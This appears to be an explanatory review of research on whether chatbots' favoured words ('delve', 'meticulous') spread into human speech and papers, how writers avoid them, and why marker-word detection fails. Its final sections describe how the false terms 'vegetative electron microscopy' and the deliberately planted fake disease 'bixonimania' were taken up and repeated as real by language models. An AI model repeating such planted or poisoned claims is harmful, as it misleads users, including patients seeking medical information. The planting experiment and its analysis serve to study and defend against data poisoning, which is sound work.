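The top 1% of scores contained 36 words, of which 28 rose after the release and 8 fell. The 95% interval for the slope excluded zero for 13 of the words that rose and 2 of those that fell. The average $\beta_{\text{post}}$ was 0.030, which is about 7% extra growth a year, or 11% over 18 months. It was still 0.027 without "delve". Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word in this group peaked about 50% above its control, but that figure uses the most favourable moment in a series that goes up and down.

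The effect fades quickly further down the list, averaging 0.013 for the top tenth of words and 0.004 for the whole vocabulary. Words that ChatGPT tends to remove did not become rarer in speech. Some favoured words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than before, even after "delve" had declined.

"Underscore" credibly declined in the podcasts, even though by 2025 it appeared in nearly 30% of the full biomedical papers that Kousha and Thelwall examined. Chatbots can evidently make a word common in a field's papers without people saying it more often.

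Yakura and colleagues also tested whether the timing mattered by repeating the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in an earlier month. They tried 28 dates that were each at least 18 months before the real release, and the average change for the top words was close to zero. At the real release date, a simplified version of the calculation gave a change of 0.033, and the change was largest, at 0.042, when they set the date to September 2023. The change at the real date was larger than at any of the 28 false dates, which gives a p-value of 1/29, or 0.034. But the false dates are a month apart and each uses three and a half years of data, so their data overlap heavily and they amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests.

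### A smaller collection of podcasts

Anderson and colleagues asked the same question with a simpler method. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology, using equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each show. Of the 34 marker words they took from earlier research, 20 appeared in the podcasts. On average, those 20 became about 23% more common, while 87 synonyms rose by about 3%, no more than chance would produce.

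The individual words differ a great deal. The table gives six of the 20, in occurrences per million words:

| Word | Before 2022 | After 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the one for "delve". Its 47% rise is close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found, but the count rose only from roughly 30 occurrences to 50, too few to show that the rise is real. The two collections may also share some shows. Anderson and colleagues chose popular podcasts, while Yakura and colleagues sampled from a catalogue of about 4.4 million series, popular or not.

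The two studies disagree about "crucial", which is among the words with a credible rise in the larger study. This may be because Anderson and colleagues compare raw rates, while Yakura and colleagues compare a word with a control. A word that was already declining can therefore fall in raw rate but rise relative to its control.

The *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied 93 episodes for each period, but its later episodes were much longer, and its share of all the words grew from about a fifth to nearly a third. The habits of one host and his guests therefore count for more in the second period. This is less of a problem in the larger study, where no single show supplied more than 0.5% of the episodes, and "delve" still rose by a factor of about 1.5 when the researchers left out the ten shows that used it most.

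### Could something other than chatbots explain the rise?

Many marker words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some may simply have begun to spread rapidly and naturally, as "awesome" and "touch base" did in the 2000s. Tom Juzek and Karolina Rudnicka, the two linguists the Reuters Institute interviewed, think chatbots are more likely speeding up existing changes than starting new ones.

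A synthetic control only partly solves this problem. It can match a word that had been rising steadily, but successful words tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and a control fitted to the slow early stretch won't predict the steep middle. Many unrelated words are unlikely to have reached that stretch just after November 2022 by coincidence, but it would be less surprising if the same fashion had influenced ChatGPT. The people who rated its answers may have liked words that were coming into fashion, as Juzek and Ward suspect, while podcasters were picking up those words from other people. Tests with false release dates can't rule this out, because the words on the list are those a model trained around 2022 preferred. The later fall of "delve" is harder to explain this way, because a word that is growing naturally doesn't usually reverse within two years, just as a leading chatbot starts to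 use it less.

New topics can also bring new words. "Align" rose in the smaller study, but that may be because technology podcasts now often discuss aligning AI with human values. In the larger study, "gpu" and "python" rose and "pandemic" and "vaccine" fell as people talked more about computing and less about COVID-19. "Boast" and "meticulous" aren't tied to topics like these, so they are better evidence that people are picking up words from models.

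Scripted speech may be the weakest point of both studies. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their episodes contain scripted advertisements and prepared questions, which they could not easily remove. Yakura and colleagues judged spontaneity from the middle of each recording to avoid introductions and endings, but they appear to count words from the whole episode. A host who talks freely for an hour may still open by reading a ChatGPT summary that uses "delve into" to describe the guest's work. Because they record only whether an episode contains a word, that one sentence would make the whole episode count. Counting words only from the middle of each episode would remove most of this problem.

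The apparent rise could also come from the control words. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT has influenced so much text that no word is certain to be unaffected. "Dose" is a particular worry because it makes up a fifth of the control for "delve". If podcasters talked about vaccine doses in 2021 and then stopped, the control would fall and "delve" would seem to rise. But even if the use of "dose" had halved, the control would have fallen by only about a tenth, and "delve" would still be more than 25% above it. The result also held under four changes to the method, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.09. The 0.09 came from a version with only ten control words, where it was the lowest p-value possible.

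Speakers may also have learned the words from one another. A podcaster who has never used ChatGPT could pick up "meticulous" from a guest who got it from a chatbot. The word would still have passed from a model into human speech. Neither study has data on which speakers had used a chatbot or how much. Anderson and colleagues write that, to show the cause directly, researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years and record what they read.

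### A picture game with a chatbot

An experiment avoids most of these difficulties because the researchers decide who sees which word. In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues registered their plan in advance and ran one with 496 people. They assigned each participant nine of 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", and randomly chose which word of each pair the chatbot would use.

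The experiment had four parts:

1. The participant looked at six pictures and chatted with a GPT-4o chatbot to work out which one it was describing. They then described the right picture aloud. There were 12 rounds, and each of the chatbot's nine words came up in four of them.
2. For three minutes, the participant did arithmetic and matched patterns.
3. With no chatbot present, the participant described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. The pictures called for the same nine words.
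4. The participant chose between the two words in each pair as a label for a picture.

During the game, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. After the break, with new pictures, the figures were 58% and 23%. In the remaining cases, they mostly used neither. When they had to choose a label, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. When asked an open question about the chatbot's language, only 15 people (3%) said they had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

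Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. Yakura and colleagues interpret the difference as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure makes a word come to mind more readily later, though three minutes is a short test of that. By the third part, participants had also said many of the words aloud, so they may have been repeating their own choices as much as the chatbot's. They were also describing pictures for another player of the same game, so it made sense to reuse words that had just worked, which they could do without noticing anything odd about the chatbot's language.

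The chatbot also had instructions never to repeat the participant's word if it differed from the chatbot's own. In everyday use, a chatbot may adopt the user's wording, which would weaken its influence on the user's word choice.

Most importantly, the participants already knew both words in each pair, and the researchers had chosen pairs with no strong difference in formality. A speaker can say "mug" instead of "cup" without changing register, whereas "delve" is rarer and more formal than "look into". The experiment makes the podcast results more believable, but it didn't test a word like "delve".

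### Talking to people after talking to a chatbot

People adapt to each other in the same way. In the experiments that *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews, a partner calls a picture a "bus" or a "coach", and researchers count how often the participant later uses the same name. *What Do We See in Them?* (2021) cites older studies in which people reused their partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer, especially a basic one. They may have been trying to make sure it understood them. That motive should be weaker with a fluent chatbot.

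Newer results are mixed. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compared second-language learners' conversations with human and AI partners. The AI offered more than twice as many new words as the human partners, but learners took up a smaller share of them (9.3% against 16.2%). There was no reliable difference after adjusting for how many words each partner offered and how much the learner spoke. In *Mind the Style* (2026), users of the chatbot NAVI did not broadly adopt its vocabulary, although their use of emotion words weakly followed the chatbot's.

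All of these studies measure people while they are still talking to the partner. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) looks at what happens afterwards. In the experiment, 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which was instructed to be either warm or formal. The formal version often wrote "regarding", for example, and the warm one often wrote "sorry". Each person then spoke for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

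Two people who discuss the same complaints will share many words anyway, so Riedl and colleagues compared each spoken utterance with the words that participant's chatbot had used and with the words someone in the other group had seen. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with what the person in the other group had seen (p = 0.0185), a difference of one word in about every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues describe the effect as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is much larger than the difference between these averages.

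The result held when they removed utterances in which people mentioned the AI. But the interviewer was asking how a team should answer complaints, and someone who had just sent five apologetic replies would have reason to talk about being sorry, whether or not they had picked up the word itself. The experiment shows that a chatbot's style can carry over into a later conversation about the same task, but it does not show a lasting change in vocabulary.

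In another experiment, Riedl and colleagues had 20 teams solve a puzzle with an "AI" voice that played recorded messages. Teams became more likely to use the voice's terms, such as "gems" rather than "diamonds". The increase was about 6 percentage points overall and 15 when the hints were useful and the voice sounded human. The human-sounding voice was an actor's and no language model was involved, so this is evidence about how people respond to an assistant they believe is AI.

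### One source among many speakers

If chatbots can influence how individuals speak, the number of people who talk to the same few models may matter more than how strongly each person is influenced. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others. The speakers have two words for the same thing, and 10% initially prefer the rarer one. At each step, a random speaker copies the preference of a random contact. Occasionally a speaker chooses without copying anyone, with a 10% chance of picking the rarer word, which keeps pulling the population back toward the original 10%.

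They then add a hub that always uses the rarer word and is linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers, or 10 to 200 people. For comparison, they run the same simulation with one person who also always uses the rarer word but has only the usual six contacts. The hub spreads the word much further, even to speakers who have no link to it, because their contacts pass the word on.

This shows that indirect spread is possible, which matters because the podcasters may never have used ChatGPT. But the hub's advantage comes largely from having more contacts, and the simulation uses no data from real speakers. Real people are also more selective about whom they copy. Levin Brinkmann, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that people are more likely to copy someone who seems knowledgeable or important. People can also turn against a word, as they may have done with "delve", which the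 simulated speakers cannot do. The simulated hub also stays fixed, whereas OpenAI's models stopped overusing "delve" within three years.

The podcast study would be difficult to repeat now. For about 18 months, one model with very distinctive habits dominated the market, and researchers could look for those habits in speech. GPT-5 overuses few of the old words, and people now divide their time among many models. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, expects word frequencies to become less revealing as models mature. He thinks researchers may have to look at sentence structure or the way people present ideas.

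### Why these studies could not find a new word

Every word that these studies tracked was already in the dictionary. The podcast study's synthetic control required a record of how people used each word before ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues kept only words that had appeared in at least 20 episodes a month on average during that period. This rule would have excluded a new word such as "actorive". Anderson and colleagues started from a list of marker words, which are existing words by definition, and the picture game used only word pairs that everyone would know.

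The studies are also limited to English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* covers more languages, but it examines written news, where a chatbot may have supplied the words.

Adopting a new word is harder than switching from one familiar word to another. A speaker who says "delve" more often already knows what it means and can expect others to know it too. Someone who wants to use a new word such as "actorive" has to remember an unfamiliar form, work out its meaning from a chatbot's use of it, and explain it to listeners.

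## What happens when people recognise a word as typical of AI?

In spring 2024, "delve" began to disappear from new scientific abstracts, soon after researchers and commentators had publicly linked it to ChatGPT. The use of "significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, kept rising. The timing suggests that some writers were avoiding words that might make readers suspect they had used a chatbot. But changes to the models would also have made "delve" rarer, and the two effects can't be separated in most of the data.

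### The decline of "delve" in papers

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of 1,294,653 papers posted on arXiv between January 2018 and December 2024. In March and April 2024, two studies drew attention to words typical of ChatGPT. One, on research papers, highlighted "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". The other, on peer reviews for AI conferences, highlighted six, including "commendable" and "meticulous". Both groups of words had been becoming more common in arXiv abstracts, but they began to decline in April.

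Geng and Trotta had published a list that April, which included "significant", "crucial" and "additionally". Use of "significant" and "additionally" kept rising through 2024. Geng and Trotta suggest this is because such common words arouse little suspicion and because fewer people had heard that AI overuses them. Their list had 11 citations when they checked, compared with 87 and 58 for the other two studies.

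Thelwall and Kousha's figures for full articles from the publisher MDPI show how large the later changes were. The table gives the share of articles containing each word:

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscore | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% |

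"Delve" lost more than half of its 2024 share in a year, but it was still about four times as common as in 2022. Publicity doesn't reliably make a word decline. "Pivotal" was on the same list as "intricate" and "showcasing" but stayed about as common as before. "Underscore" nearly doubled in frequency, although Kobak and colleagues had drawn attention to it in 2024.

Most marker words have not declined. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It found 796 words that surged after 2022 and 71 that rose and then dropped, including "delve", "realm" and "endeavor". The rise and drop were most pronounced in computer science, where researchers took up chatbots early. The data are yearly, so for a word that peaked in 2024, only the 2025 figure shows the drop.

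The decline came later in engineering abstracts. The 31 marker words that Cokyasar tracked peaked in June 2025 at 58.4 per 10,000 words and fell to 51.5 by December, still nearly twice the level expected from the old trend. Between the first and second halves of the year, "showcase" fell by 34%, "additionally" by 28% and "crucial" by 21%, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%.

### Three causes of the same decline

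A marker word can become rarer because authors delete it from text a chatbot wrote, because developers change the chatbot, or because people stop using the word in their own writing and speech.

Geng and Trotta favour the first explanation for the fall in 2024. Other researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, but the fall began in April, and a new model would take time to affect published abstracts. This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the trigger, but it doesn't rule out a less publicised update to the models ChatGPT was already running, and it does little to explain why the decline continued. Authors can also ask the chatbot to avoid a word. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer in its output but did not disappear.

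The later changes fit the second explanation better. In the MDPI articles, "delve" fell and "underscore" rose, just as they had between the two OpenAI models that Juzek and Ward compared.

Phrases can also become more common as models use them more. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that "rather than" was seven times as frequent in computational linguistics papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They then had several models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real ones. GPT-4o used the phrase in 78 of its 400 first drafts, and the newer GPT-6-sol used it in all 400. GPT-4o's papers were much shorter, but it also used the phrase far less often per 1,000 words.

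The evidence for the third explanation is mostly anecdotal. Levin Brinkmann, who worked on the podcast study, says in the newsletter article *ai speak* that many people have stopped using "delve" and the em dash to avoid being accused of using a chatbot.

Different data would be needed to test each cause:

- **Deletion by authors.** Researchers could compare a chatbot's draft with the version that the author submitted. Zamaraeva and colleagues came close to this with 793 papers that had more than one version on arXiv, and found "rather than" slightly more common in the latest version than in the first. But authors probably do most of their editing before they post anything, so document histories or chat logs would be better.
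- **Changes to the models.** Researchers could give the same abstracts to each model that was in use over the period. If "delve" fell faster in papers than in the models' output, authors were probably removing it.
- **Avoidance in people's own language.** If authors only delete a chatbot's words, or the chatbot stops supplying them, a word should return to its old frequency and stay there. People who drop a word they would once have used themselves can push it lower. This test works only where no chatbot has edited the text, because GPT-5 tends to remove "delve" from what people write.

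Speech is therefore the best place to look for the third cause, but the podcast data on "delve" are too uncertain to show whether it is present.

### An experiment on sounding human

*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, describes two ways that models change language. People pick up a model's words through exposure, but they also change their wording so that readers won't take them for a machine. Mezeklieva compares this avoidance with anti-languages, such as thieves' slang, which a group uses to set itself apart. An anti-language has to keep changing as outsiders learn it, and writers who avoid a chatbot's style may face the same problem, since later models can learn from what they write.

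The experiment simulated this race with 105 native English speakers in 21 chains of five. Each chain began with a news article of about 200 words written by GPT-5.2. The first person edited it to make it seem more human-written, and each later person edited the previous person's version. Everyone also saw two sample texts meant to show how the AI currently wrote. After the first round, GPT-5.2 produced these samples by imitating the previous person's edits, so the AI's supposed style kept changing to match what people had done. A chain would stop early if two people in a row said that their edits had not made the text seem more human.

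No chain stopped early. Only five people said they had failed. Three of them were in the last round, and three of the five had made no edits. This is weak evidence that the edits worked, because the editors judged their own success and no outside reader compared the versions.

Vocabulary changed most clearly. Mezeklieva measured lexical diversity as the average number of words in a text before repetition lowers the ratio of distinct words to total words below 0.72. This average fell by about 10 words per round (p < 0.001), from starting values of roughly 115 to 290. Sentence structure did not change consistently. Errors became somewhat more common in the early rounds, but the trend was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

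Participants often said they had chosen plainer words. One changed "radical overhaul" to "big overhaul" because "radical" felt too formal. Participants' reasons showed no steady trend from round to round, although in an exploratory analysis some seemed to shift in one direction and then back.

The experiment had no comparison chains in which people edited for another purpose, such as clarity. Repeated editing might simplify vocabulary whatever the goal, so avoidance may not be the only cause of the decline. The participants also believed that a machine had written the text they were revising, so their edits were closer to deleting a chatbot's words than to giving up their own.

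Avoidance could in principle produce new words as well as remove old ones, as it does in thieves' slang. In *ai speak*, the linguist Adam Aleksic describes internet abbreviations that "only humans can understand", at least until language models learn them. Mezeklieva's participants simplified their wording instead. They had no way to agree on new words with one another, and a news article has to be clear to strangers.

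### What it costs to sound like a chatbot

People have reason to avoid marker words if readers think less of writers who seem to have used AI. There is good evidence that readers do when they are told AI was used. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers judged writing more harshly as the disclosed share of AI writing increased, and many saw heavy use as lazy.

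A marker word suggests AI use but doesn't prove it, and readers vary in how well they judge such evidence. Mezeklieva reviews a study in which five people who often used chatbots for writing classified 300 articles. Their majority vote was correct for 299, partly because they noticed words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". In another study, 63 professors correctly identified 57% of machine-written thesis excerpts and 64% of human ones.

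Two studies measured reactions to particular wording. Juzek and Ward's participants somewhat preferred abstracts without "delve". Zamaraeva and colleagues had two readers label 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing where each came from. The readers found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, but they seldom agreed on which ones. Both had co-written the study and had expected the newer uses to annoy them more.

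In both cases, people judged the text, not the writer. Nobody seems to have published a more direct experiment, in which readers see the same passage with either "delve" or "explore", are told nothing about AI, and rate how competent and honest the writer seems. The experiment could also vary what readers are told about the writer's first language or country.

Suspicion of marker words may affect some writers more than others. Cokyasar found that these words rose 88% above trend among authors based in countries where English is not the main language of research, and 58% among other authors. Readers who treat the words as a warning sign will therefore suspect the first group more often, including members who used no chatbot. Cokyasar also cites research showing that automatic detectors often misclassify competent academic prose by non-native writers. Those detectors analyse whole texts, so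 this doesn't show that marker words cause the errors.

Many Nigerians objected in 2024 when Paul Graham treated "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, but no experiment has tested whether readers judge Nigerian writers more harshly for using it. No one knows how often a marker word alone leads to a false accusation of using AI.

Few authors say that they used AI. In Cokyasar's sample of full engineering articles, 3.7% of those from 2025 included a statement that an AI tool had helped with the writing. One reason may be that authors fear losing trust, but journal rules clearly matter too. About four in five of the statements appeared in journals from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration.

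### Why a published list stops working

A word is useful for detection only if chatbots use it much more than unaided writers do. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that a chatbot helped to write, $a$ the share of those texts that contain the word, and $h$ the share of unaided texts that contain it. The probability that a chatbot helped with a text containing the word is

$$P(\text{chatbot} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)h}.$$

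Suppose that chatbots helped with half of all texts, and that the word appears in 10% of those ($a$) and 0.5% of the rest ($h$). (These figures are invented.) A text containing the word then has a 95% probability of having been written with a chatbot's help. If authors start deleting the word and developers train it out of their models, $a$ might fall to 1%, which lowers the probability to 67%. If unaided writers have also picked up the word, doubling $h$ to 1%, the probability falls to 50%. If they avoid the word instead, $h$ falls and the probability rises.

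The result is worst for people whose English has always included the word. If $h$ is 2% for them and $a$ has fallen to 1%, the probability that a text of theirs containing the word was written with AI help is only 33%, but a reader who still relies on the old list would suspect them anyway.

Researchers who estimate chatbot use across many papers have begun to choose words that writers are unlikely to avoid. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) used fifteen words that kept becoming more common after the publicity of March 2024. They include "potential", "significant" and "these", which are so common that few authors would think to remove them. Because they are so common, finding them in a single text is almost no evidence of chatbot use, and Geng and Trotta recommend such words only for measuring large collections.

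Even an unpublished list would go out of date as the models changed. One based on GPT-4o's papers would probably have left out "rather than". Removing that phrase may not help for long either, because some models also make the same contrast in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 revised their own papers, they added many more constructions of the form "X, not Y".

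## How does a false term spread through papers, search engines and chatbots?

A false term names something that doesn't exist. Many readers now distrust the word "delve", but a false technical term looks to them like any other jargon. The two best-documented cases are "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonexistent laboratory technique whose name arose by accident, and "bixonimania", a fake disease that a researcher planted on purpose. Language models didn't coin either term, but they did repeat both. It is much less certain that people picked the terms up from models.

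### A scan, a dot and 22 papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Scanning electron microscopes are common laboratory equipment, but "vegetative" is a term from bacteriology for cells that are growing, as opposed to dormant spores. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated errors.

The first arose when two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* were digitized. The journal used two columns, and the software read straight across them. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, describes a page from 1959 on which "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Only the digital text contains the phrase.

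The second error is in Farsi, where the words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by one dot. If an author types the wrong word, even a correct English translation will say "vegetative microscope". Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts.

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspicious papers, first guessed that an AI model picked up the phrase from the 1959 page and that fraudulent authors then copied it from one another. Readers of the Retraction Watch article pointed out the Farsi words, and Retraction Watch published a follow-up about them. The Farsi explanation fits the papers better, because most had authors from Iran and the first two appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The old scans may still matter, because they put the phrase on the web, where a model could learn it.

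Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase on April 15, 2025. Retraction Watch had found nearly two dozen earlier that year, so the phrase was not spreading quickly. A search today would be harder to interpret, because many articles now discuss the error.

### What the models had learned

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. In an example from a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next one. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

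Snoswell and colleagues call such an error a digital fossil, meaning that it is preserved in training data and repeated by models. They think GPT-3 most likely learned this one from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. GPT-3 was trained mostly on that archive, GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT on books and Wikipedia. Model size is another possible explanation, because GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data. Outsiders can't easily separate the two explanations, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data and Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes.

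The test is good evidence that the models had memorised the phrase, but weaker evidence that they would use it in new writing. People who ask a chatbot to draft a paper don't usually begin with a snippet from one of these articles. Without such a snippet, a model should nearly always write "scanning electron microscopy", because that term is so much more common. A better test would be to have a model draft thousands of methods sections, then count how often the false term appears.

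Snoswell and colleagues also didn't show that any of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model. The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, as models were spreading, but paper mills, which sell fake papers or places on an author list, could also have spread it by reusing text. Retraction Watch reports that one of the papers, published in 2022, matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship on the messaging platform Telegram. A chemist questioned the phrase in that paper before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the phrase must have come from another source, possibly an earlier model or translation program.

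GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current models. A repeat would need to check separately whether a model completes the phrase and whether it treats the term as real when asked about it. A model trained on text about the error might describe the term as nonsense when asked, yet still use it to complete an old sentence.

### Three publishers, three responses

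Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024 for reasons that included "nonstandard phrases", compromised peer review and irrelevant references. MDPI corrected another paper, changing the false term to "scanning electron microscopy".

Elsevier at first defended the use of the term in a February 2024 paper. The journal's editor had accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used the technique to study cellulose made by bacteria. According to Snoswell and colleagues, Elsevier later issued a correction.

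The editor's reading was wrong but understandable. "Transmission electron microscopy" is a real technique, so putting a different word in front of "electron microscopy" seems to name another variety. Schmid calls this effect hypostatization. The editor found a meaning for a phrase that had none, and his explanation could have made the term seem more legitimate.

The phrase is now one of the warning signs used by the Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool that searches 130 million articles a week for suspicious wording, including odd substitutes such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Its website lists ACM and AIP Publishing among the publishers that use it. The tool can find new copies of a phrase only after somebody has noticed that phrase.

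### A disease invented for students

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the fake disease bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she needed a fake researcher and a fake university because both models and people treat universities as reliable sources. Her team consulted doctors and patients to limit possible harm.

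The disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens. Even its name should make a doctor suspicious, since "-mania" is a suffix for psychiatric conditions. The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed.

*Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* went online on April 26, 2024, eleven days after submission and one day after the server approved it. Its fictional authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, reported that the condition affects about one person in 90,000 and that a program could detect it with 92% accuracy. The results section states that "this entire paper is made up". The paper credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise to a colleague at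 Starfleet Academy.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on May 6, two days after submission. It describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" with skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that covers green to red.

The jokes are obvious in the full papers, but the abstracts are much more serious. Neither abstract mentions that the disease is fictional, and the only joke in the first is the wrong wavelengths. A person or program that reads only the abstracts would miss the clearest warnings.

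### Chatbot answers within weeks

Chatbots were describing the invented disease bixonimania as real by April 2024, according to a *Nature* report summarised in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

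Osmanovic Thunström designed the project around Common Crawl, but the dates make it unlikely that these first answers came from training. At the end of April, the first preprint had been online for less than five days, and the team had begun posting about the disease only early that year. Developers usually need months to turn new web pages into a finished model. A chatbot connected to a search engine can use a page almost at once, because it fetches the page and adds the text to the prompt. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions such live connections as a weakness. Asking the same questions with web search switched on and off would have shown whether the answers came from training or search.

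The answers also need to be compared with answers about invented diseases that nobody had written about, because chatbots of that period sometimes explained made-up terms with no source. Copilot's remark could apply to almost any rare condition. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the planted pages had reached it, provided the question didn't mention blue light first.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, about which far more had been written. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned time in front of a screen. A patient would therefore have been much more likely to hear of bixonimania after asking about screens or finding the name somewhere else.

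### From a preprint to a medical journal

The term entered a peer-reviewed journal on November 27, 2024. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). In their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

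The meaning of bixonimania changed between the preprint and the article. The preprint describes pink eyelids, but the article treats bixonimania as a form of periorbital melanosis (dark circles), which it defines as brown or dark brown patches. Further research "is warranted" in the preprint's abstract but "is underway" in the article. Banchhor and colleagues had also found that patients with severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens than those with mild ones, about 6.6 hours compared with 3.1, which fitted well with a disease caused by screen light.

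It isn't clear how they came across the preprint. They may have read only its abstract, or a chatbot may have suggested it. If a chatbot did, a false term would have passed from a model into the medical literature, but no published evidence shows that this happened.

Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because its name now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but she gives no counts of chatbot answers from before and after the article.

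The journal *Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The *Retraction* (2026) notice attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* on April 10, after *Nature* reported the case and almost two years after the paper went online.

### Why a few pages are enough

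Banchhor and colleagues mention that a web search for dark circle treatments returns about 150 million results, so four new pages on that subject would be hard to find. Almost nothing existed about bixonimania except four pages, so any search for the name would find them. A chatbot that relied on the results would have had nothing to contradict them.

When a model predicts what follows "bixonimania is", the most relevant examples in its training data are the sentences that contain the name. If all of them describe a skin disease, the model is unlikely to predict "fictional" as the next word. For a familiar disease, the training data would contain thousands of accurate sentences alongside a few false ones.

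Doctors don't write pages to say that an unheard-of disease doesn't exist. Corrections appear only after someone notices the false term, so the first pages about it go uncorrected for a time. Specialised vocabulary makes the problem worse because readers don't expect to know every word. Someone who has never heard of bixonimania may assume that only specialists have.

This scarcity also makes the error easier to correct. Once journalists had covered the hoax and Wikipedia had an article on it, accurate pages soon outnumbered the planted ones, and several chatbots changed their answers. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to correct because a model can answer a direct question about the term correctly and still have memorised passages that contain it.

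Osmanovic Thunström warns that other people could plant false terms for malicious purposes. This is easy to believe, since her invented disease spread without a large campaign and despite the many clues she left that it was fake. But one example isn't enough to tell how many pages a false term usually needs to spread. In a larger study, researchers could invent a few dozen harmless terms, plant each on a different number of pages, and keep some unpublished for comparison.

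### Why a keyword filter also removes the corrections

The simplest way to keep a false term out of a model is to delete every training document that contains it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete legitimate references to the term, including their own article. A keyword filter can't distinguish a paper that uses the phrase by mistake from one that explains the mistake, so it would also remove the Retraction Watch reports and any correction notice that quotes the wrong wording.

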